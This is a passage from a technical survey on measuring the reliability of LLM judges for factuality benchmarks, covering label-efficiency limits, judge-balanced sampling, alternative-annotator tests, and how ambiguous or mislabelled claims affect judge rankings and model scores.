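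*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) studies judge error that changes with the version of the system under test, and cites a method that transfers a judge's calibration to new models using observed features of their answers. Such methods can adjust only for differences that have been measured. Drawing a fresh random sample from each new model avoids this limitation but requires new labels every time.

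### The factor-of-two limit

A cleverer method has little room to get more out of 200 labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for unbiased methods that treat the judge as a black box. The proof assumes that each label is one of two values, and that the data are a random sample of items with both human and judge labels, plus any number of items with judge labels only. Under these conditions, no method has a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight, so none can multiply the effective number of human labels by more than 1 / (1 − *ρ*²).

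They then show that *ρ*² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, using the judge at most doubles the effective number of human labels. The condition is meant to describe a new model that is better at its task than the judge is at judging it.

For factuality labels, the condition has a simple meaning. If 95% of a model's claims are supported, a program that always says "supported" agrees with the truth 95% of the time. The limit applies to any judge that does no better than this program, or in other words, any judge whose flags are right at most half the time. The judge in the example is one of these, and its factor of 1.5 is below the limit. For a judge that does better than chance, the limit follows from writing the squared correlation as a product:

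*ρ*² = [(precision − *π*) / (1 − *π*)] × [(sensitivity − flagged) / (1 − flagged)]

If precision (the share of flags that are correct) is at most 0.5, so is the first factor. The second factor is at most 1, so *ρ*² is at most 0.5.

A more accurate judge can exceed this limit. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, 83% of its flags would be correct, and 200 manual labels would give as precise an estimate as about 740 without the judge. In Dorner and colleagues' general version of the limit, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of four. They expect larger savings where judging is much easier than answering. This condition fits a judge with a reliable reference answer better than one that has to search the web. Savings should also be larger for weak models, whose errors are common.

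Their experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on expert preferences between chatbot answers (MT-Bench). With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B, and it was often well below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat. The limit depends on the difference between the judge and the model it evaluates, and both have improved since then.

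High agreement does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the manual labelling needed. If 5% of claims are unsupported, a judge that flags 5% at random reports the right error rate and agrees with the truth on 90.5% of claims. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth, so they add no information to the human labels. High agreement does not guarantee correct rankings either. A judge with 90% agreement on every model could overstate one model's score by 10 points and understate another's by 10, so in the worst case it guarantees the right order only for models more than 20 points apart. Dorner and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, ranking leading models by the judge's scores alone would require over 99% agreement on each model.

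### Samples balanced on the judge's verdicts

Since unsupported claims are rare, it makes sense to look for them among the claims a judge has flagged. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* did this when it had people check whether YouTube videos support the claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro cites them for. One of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash, flagged between 3.8% and 6.0% of claims, depending on the subject. A random sample of 100 claims would have contained about five that it had flagged, so the researchers chose samples in which it had flagged about half.

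One annotator labelled 101 of these claims, and Gemini agreed on 95.0% of them. It flagged all 46 claims that the annotator found unsupported, raised five false alarms, and correctly passed the other 50.

These figures describe the balanced sample. Estimates for the whole dataset have to weight each group by its share of all claims. If Gemini flags 5% of 10,000 claims, it flags 500 and passes 9,500. Each flagged claim in the labelled sample then represents about 10 flagged claims in the dataset, and each passed claim represents 190 passed ones.

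| | In the balanced sample | Reweighted to 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 46 | 451 |
| False alarms | 5 | 49 |
| Misses | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Specificity | 91% | 99.5% |
| Share of claims unsupported | 46% | 4.5% |

Reweighting makes the judge look better here, but it also shows how little the sample can establish about misses. Zero errors among 50 passed claims is compatible with a true error rate of about 7%. At that rate, Gemini would have missed nearly 700 unsupported claims among the 9,500 it passed, and its sensitivity would be about 40%. If the annotator had found one unsupported claim among the 50, sensitivity would have been 98% in the sample and about 70% after reweighting.

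Gemini disagreed with the other annotator on 10 of 102 claims, and the audit does not report how many of these were misses. If Gemini had flagged half of the sample, the unsupported share would be about 4% if all ten were false alarms and about 24% if all ten were misses. Both are compatible with the reported 90.2% agreement.

The weights also matter for the other judges. GPT-5.2 flagged 12.2% to 18.7% of claims, two to three times as many as Gemini, so at least half of its flags were on claims that Gemini had passed. Such claims make up half of the sample but about 95% of the dataset. The annotator who checked 101 claims found no errors in the 50 that Gemini had passed. Judged against this annotator, every flag GPT-5.2 raised among those 50 was a false alarm, and each should count as 190 claims. The unweighted 94.1% agreement between GPT-5.2 and this annotator may therefore overstate how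 often they would agree across the full dataset.

Choosing claims by the judge's verdict is a good design as long as the researchers reweight the results. For the judge that flags 8.75% of claims, labelling 100 flagged and 100 passed claims would reduce the margin to about 2.0 points, the same as labelling about 430 random claims. That is more than twice the 200 claims labelled, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the labelled items are a random sample. The estimate is somewhat optimistic, because on average only one of the 100 passed claims would be unsupported, and a given sample could easily contain none or three.

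### Tests for replacing an annotator

The methods so far estimate an error rate and need correct labels to do so. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, assume that no such labels are available and test whether a judge is as good a choice as hiring another annotator of the same kind. The test needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

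The test leaves out one annotator at a time. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo label 100 claims, and the test leaves out Ana. For each claim, it counts how many of Ben's and Cleo's labels match the judge's and how many match Ana's. The judge or Ana gets a point for having more matches, and both get one if they tie. Suppose they tie on 84 claims, the judge does better on 9 and Ana does better on 7. The judge's *advantage probability*, the share of claims on which it gets a point, is then 0.93, and Ana's is 0.91.

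A statistical test then checks whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than Ana's minus a margin. Because a judge costs less than a person, the margin lets researchers accept one that is slightly worse. With no margin, the judge's lead of 0.02 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.3). With a margin of 0.1, the same data give p ≈ 0.002, so the judge beats Ana. Researchers repeat the test for Ben and Cleo and correct for running several tests. If the judge beats at least half of the annotators, they may use it in place of a person. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with at least one prompt.

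A pass means that the judge agrees with the other annotators about as well as a human annotator does, within the margin. It doesn't show how often the judge is right, and a useless judge can pass when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose 5% of claims are unsupported and three annotators each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, with independent errors. A program that always says "supported" would match the other two annotators better than the left-out annotator does on 4.4% of claims and worse on 2.6%. It would probably pass, because most of the annotators' flags are false alarms that the other annotators don't share. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified procedure for unbalanced labels, and a factuality benchmark should use it.

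The test also needs each person to label enough items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated only ten pairs each, too few to test the judge against any one of them, so the paper reports the average advantage probability instead. Because ties count in the judge's favour, that number is hard to interpret without the same figure for human annotators.

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the same people to label every item, a condition that 11 of the paper's 20 datasets did not meet. The test requires at least three human labels per item but not the annotators' identities. It repeatedly draws a random set of items, with replacement, and selects, for example, three human labels for each. It measures agreement among these labels with Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one label per item with the judge's and measures agreement again. The judge passes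 if agreement falls by no more than a set margin in at least 95% of the draws.

The margin depends on how much people disagree. By default, the test allows replacing a label to increase disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha, by 10%. If alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha can fall to 0.56. If alpha is 0.90, it can fall only to 0.89. Because alpha corrects for chance, this test would catch the program that always outputs "supported". In the example with three imperfect annotators, replacing one of them with the program lowers alpha from 0.33 to about 0.15, which is more than the drop of 0.07 that the margin allows.

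Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). The number rose to 95 (47%) when each judge used the best of five prompting techniques for it, although trying five techniques also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. The outcome depended mainly on the task, so passing on one dataset is weak evidence that a judge will pass on another. Judges that passed with 300 items often needed only about 100.

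Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if alpha among the human annotators is at least 0.2, since otherwise there is little shared judgment to preserve. Even when the annotators agree well, the test cannot detect mistakes that the judge shares with them, and these mistakes help the judge pass. The test also penalises a judge for catching a subtle error that most annotators miss, like those that Huang and colleagues' specialists overlooked, because the judge's correct answer lowers the panel's agreement.

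## Claims with no single right label

For some claims, two people can read the same document with equal care and choose different labels, both for good reasons. A judge that contradicts the gold label on such a claim has not necessarily made a mistake. The calculations for small samples do not account for this, because they assume that every claim has one right label and that a careful annotator will find it.

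### Wrong labels and ambiguous claims

A label is wrong when the evidence clearly supports a different one. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a malaria vaccine trial. Malaria infected 5 of the 14 vaccinated patients and all 6 patients on a placebo, and the claim is that the two infection rates differ by 0.643. The claim is supported, since 1 − 5/14 = 0.643, but GPT-4o rejected it because it counted 13 vaccinated patients instead of 14.

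Rechecking does not settle an ambiguous claim in this way. Seo and colleagues found 159 such claims and sorted nearly all of them into four types:

- *Contextual ambiguity (38%).* The source lacks a detail that would settle the claim. In one case, an article about a fashion photographer has only the surname Richardson, and the claim is about Terry Richardson.
- *Linguistic ambiguity (30%).* The wording allows more than one reading. After an offensive tweet, a spokesperson for the bookmaker Paddy Power said, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." The claim is that the company apologised.
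- *Knowledge-level ambiguity (20%).* The claim follows only if the reader knows something that is not in the source. One football claim is supported for readers who know "Red Devils" as a nickname for Manchester United.
- *Numerical ambiguity (10%).* The label depends on how much rounding is acceptable. The source puts the average American man's weight at 197.9 pounds, and the claim is "around 198 pounds".

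The last example is weak, because "around" easily covers a tenth of a pound. So people can disagree about whether a claim is ambiguous, as well as about its label.

Some claims look ambiguous only because the annotator has too little context. *VISTA* (2025), which presents a method for checking conversations turn by turn, compares its own labels with those of existing benchmarks. It reports a few turns that the benchmarks labeled unverifiable but that could be verified from earlier parts of the conversation.

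In other cases, neither more context nor more discussion settles the label. For *FECT* (2025), annotators labelled claims about customer service conversations and met several times to discuss their disagreements. They could agree that a customer was satisfied when the messages implied it, but they could not agree about a customer's frustration when no message implied it. Annotators could label such claims unsupported, but they would need that rule before they started.

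Experts also disagree about how to label claims. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, expert evaluators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.39 when they verified claims. Senior experts then set one final label for each claim, but this doesn't show that the other experts were wrong.

### Cleaning fourteen benchmarks

Seo and colleagues wanted to know whether wrong and ambiguous labels change which judge looks best. They drew 1,749 claims from 14 datasets that test grounded factuality, about half of them labelled supported. Checking a claim by hand took around four minutes, so they used models to narrow the search:

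1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) labelled every claim and explained their verdicts. The researchers kept the 40% of claims on which at least one model contradicted the original label.
2. GPT-4o-mini checked whether each explanation covered the whole claim, matched its verdict and reasoned soundly. The researchers kept a claim only if an explanation passed all three checks, which left 344 claims, or 19.7% of the total.
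3. Two researchers read each remaining claim and answered two questions. Is the model's reasoning correct? Is anything about it debatable?

When neither researcher found anything debatable, they counted the original label as wrong if both judged the reasoning correct, and the model as wrong if both judged it incorrect. They treated all other claims as ambiguous. Their first-round agreement was only 52.4%, so they reviewed their conflicts to separate real ambiguity from mistakes. The conflicts included 106 claims on which they disagreed about the reasoning although neither had found anything debatable.

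The researchers found 159 ambiguous claims, 117 wrong labels and 68 model errors. The models were right in 63% of the disputes with a clear answer (117 of 185). That figure may overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers read a model's argument before deciding, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT.

The researchers then built two datasets. CLEARFACTS has the corrected labels and leaves out the ambiguous claims. GRAYFACTS has only the ambiguous claims, with their original labels. The table shows macro F1 for five of the nine judges they ranked.

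| Judge | Before cleaning | Rank | CLEARFACTS | Rank | GRAYFACTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 | 11.1 |

After the cleaning, MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth. The drop is smaller than the ranks suggest, because MiniCheck is within two points of both the third- and fourth-placed judges, and each score has a margin of error of roughly two points on about 1,590 claims. The change relative to o1 is more substantial, with MiniCheck going from 0.7 points ahead to 4.2 points behind.

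Because Seo and colleagues rechecked only disagreements, the cleaning also favours judges that resemble the four models that did the screening. They left those four out of the ranking for this reason, but o1 comes from the same company as o3-mini, one of the four, and may judge claims similarly. MiniCheck's high rank clearly depended on disputed claims, but it is less certain that the new ranking is correct.

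This selection effect is strongest in GRAYFACTS. A judge that flipped a coin would score between 33 and 50 on average, depending on the balance of labels, whereas o1 scored 9.4. Ambiguity alone can't explain a score that far below chance. Claims entered GRAYFACTS only if a model had contradicted their label, so other models tend to contradict it too. Seo and colleagues suggest that the source datasets treat ambiguous cases differently, which may be true but would not by itself produce scores this low.

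Comparing judges with each other is more informative than comparing them with the original labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of CLEARFACTS but only 69.2% of GRAYFACTS, so capable judges do disagree more about claims that people find debatable.

Nobody inspected the other 1,405 claims (80%). Preliminary experiments suggested that few of them were ambiguous or mislabelled, but if 5% are ambiguous, that adds 70 ambiguous claims and raises the ambiguous share from 9% to 13%.

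The original datasets probably contain more ambiguity, because an earlier filter removed about 42% of the claims as unclear or unverifiable. The filter was crude because a model classified each claim without seeing the source document. It removed claims such as "Employees have 52 days to accept", which the document might have made clear. In a separate test on 100 claims from each dataset, the filter kept 94 from one and only 15 from another. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous labels to the full datasets.

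### When raters must choose one label

Validation studies usually ask each rater for one label and treat the majority's choice as the correct label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that this can lead researchers to pick the wrong judge. They call an item indeterminate if a rater could reasonably accept more than one label for it. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an earlier workshop paper, distinguishes two causes of indeterminacy: an instruction may lack the context needed to make its meaning clear, or it may use a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

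Suppose five raters label the claim that Paddy Power apologised. One accepts only "supported", and the other four think either label is reasonable. When they have to choose, two of the four pick "supported" and two pick "unsupported". "Supported" wins by three votes to two, so a judge that answers "unsupported" is marked wrong, even though four of the five raters find that answer reasonable.

Suppose a validation sample of ten claims has six clear ones and four ambiguous ones like this. Judge A mislabels one clear claim and labels all four ambiguous claims supported. Judge B labels every clear claim correctly and labels the ambiguous ones unsupported.

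| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear claims labelled correctly | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Verdict on the four ambiguous claims | supported | unsupported |
| Score against the majority label | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Score if any label that most raters accept is correct | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The usual method selects Judge A, even though Judge A made the only indefensible mistake. Judge B is rejected because it labels doubtful claims differently from the raters. If the benchmark's users would rather treat doubtful claims as unsupported, Judge B also suits them better.

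More raters would not solve the problem. The same three-to-two vote could come from raters who mostly accept both labels, or from a real disagreement in which three accept only "supported" and two accept only "unsupported". Guerdan and colleagues prove that we cannot in general distinguish these cases from forced choices, however many raters take part. The exception is a task that tells raters what to do when more than one label fits, for example by adding a "maybe" option for that case.

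One remedy is to ask raters and judges for every label that could reasonably apply, called a response set. This approach was tested with nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. In the largest gap reported, the judge that the usual method selected performed 31% worse than the one selected with response sets.

The tasks include factuality and more subjective properties such as toxicity. In an earlier version of the paper, Mistral Small ranked first of eight judges on toxicity when measured against response sets, but seventh when measured against forced choices. Forced choices should distort rankings less on a factuality benchmark whose claims are mostly clear, because fewer labels depend on how a judge resolves doubt.

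### Ways of scoring ambiguous claims

How a benchmark treats ambiguous claims also affects the scores of the models that wrote them. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 80 are clearly supported, 10 clearly unsupported and 10 ambiguous. When raters have to pick one label, three of five choose "supported" for each ambiguous claim.

| Treatment of ambiguous claims | Model's score | What the score measures |
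|---|---|---|
| Take the majority label | 90% | The share of claims that most raters call supported when they have to choose |
| Drop the claims | 89% | The share supported among claims with one clear label |
| Keep the distribution of ratings | 86% | The average share of raters who call a claim supported |
| Allow several labels | 80% to 90% | The share supported on every reading, and the share supported on at least one |
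| Tighten the question | 80% to 90%, depending on the rule | The share supported under a stated rule |

Dropping ambiguous claims, as in CLEARFACTS, works well for comparing judges, because all the remaining errors are real. It is riskier for scoring the models that write the answers. If the model in the example reworded its ten unsupported claims so vaguely that they became ambiguous, its score would rise from 89% to 100%. A benchmark that drops claims should therefore publish how many it dropped from each model's answers.

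The number of claims researchers drop also depends on how narrow their exclusion criteria are. Niwa and colleagues excluded only 20 claims from JSFactCheckBench, about 1%, as malformed or impossible to interpret. They kept opinions and other statements that are neither true nor false but gave them a separate label.

Keeping the full distribution of raters' votes preserves information that a majority vote discards, but a judge can then do well only by predicting how people vote. When raters split three to two on a claim, no single verdict can match more than 60% of them, so across all claims in the example, even the best judge would agree with a randomly chosen rater only 96% of the time. Five raters are also too few to measure the split well, since three votes out of five are compatible with a true share anywhere from 23% to 88%.

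A more serious problem is that raters' mistakes look like ambiguity in a distribution of labels. If two of five raters overlook a wrong digit in the number of a council resolution, the distribution records the claim as 40% supported, although it is false. Researchers who keep distributions still have to correct wrong labels first, and they need the raters' reasons to distinguish mistakes from ambiguity. The *NewsBench* researchers collected such reasons, which let them diagnose why their experts disagreed.

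Allowing several labels per claim avoids penalising a judge for a defensible verdict. In *NewsBench*, the judge's macro F1 was 0.69 against the final labels, yet about 85% of its "false" verdicts were correct or at least defensible. Researchers should collect the acceptable labels before they see the judge's verdicts, because otherwise those verdicts influence the standard. They should also track how often raters accept both labels, since a benchmark that accepted both for every claim would give every judge a perfect score.

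The same caution applies to checks of disagreements between a judge and an older dataset. Huang and colleagues looked at 36 such disagreements in one comparison and attributed 32 to "annotation noise", which covers both subjective claims and labels that the evidence contradicts. Disagreeing with a contradicted label is evidence that the judge is accurate, but a disagreement over a subjective claim is little evidence either way.

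Tightening the question tries to remove the ambiguity before anyone assigns a label. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, do this for outside knowledge. They had people label 2,044 sentences from summaries, using a separate category called Out-Dependent. If *D* is the document, *E* is knowledge about the world and *s* is the sentence, then *s* is Out-Dependent when

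*D* ⊭ *s*, but *D* ∪ *E* ⊨ *s*

where ⊨ means "logically implies". In other words, the document alone does not establish the sentence, but the document and outside knowledge together do. One article states that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. The sentence is Out-Dependent because the reader has to know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page for every such label.

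On average, about 9% of the sentences in a model's summaries were Out-Dependent. A benchmark that counted these sentences as errors would report average scores about nine points lower than one that accepted them. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinations, so the rule for outside knowledge can affect a leading model's score more than its hallucinations do.

The category still leaves some room for judgment. Ding and colleagues treat the meanings of words as part of the document, not as outside knowledge, but people could disagree about whether linking "green jacket" to winning the Masters takes knowledge of an expression or of golf. They also have a separate Ambiguous class for sentences with several readings. One summary states that a factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The sentence is supported if 2007 refers to the protests but not if it refers to the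 move, so the annotators recorded both labels.

A judge's instructions can also set a stricter standard for support. When Seo and colleagues told judges to accept a claim if the document strongly implied it, o1 labeled about 86% of the claims in GRAYFACTS as supported. The share fell to about 60% when they used a stricter prompt, under which any missing information made a claim unsupported, and added nine worked examples. They made both changes at once, so the effects can't be separated. If a judge and its annotators follow different rules, some of their disagreements will reflect the rules rather than the judge's ability.

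A clear rule makes labels easier to reproduce, but it doesn't make scores comparable between benchmarks with different rules. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two criteria, and the same answer can be correctly labeled as passing one and failing the other.

How well tightening works depends on the type of ambiguity. A stated tolerance, such as the accepted ranges in SimpleQA Verified, settles most numerical cases, and a rule about outside knowledge settles most knowledge-level ones. Stating a date and the permitted sources, as JSFactCheckBench does, supplies some of the missing context. Linguistic ambiguity is harder to remove, because no general rule can determine what "2007" refers to in the factory sentence. Researchers could rewrite the sentence before labelling it, but they would be scoring their own interpretation instead of what the model wrote. For such claims, recording both labels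 is more accurate than choosing one.
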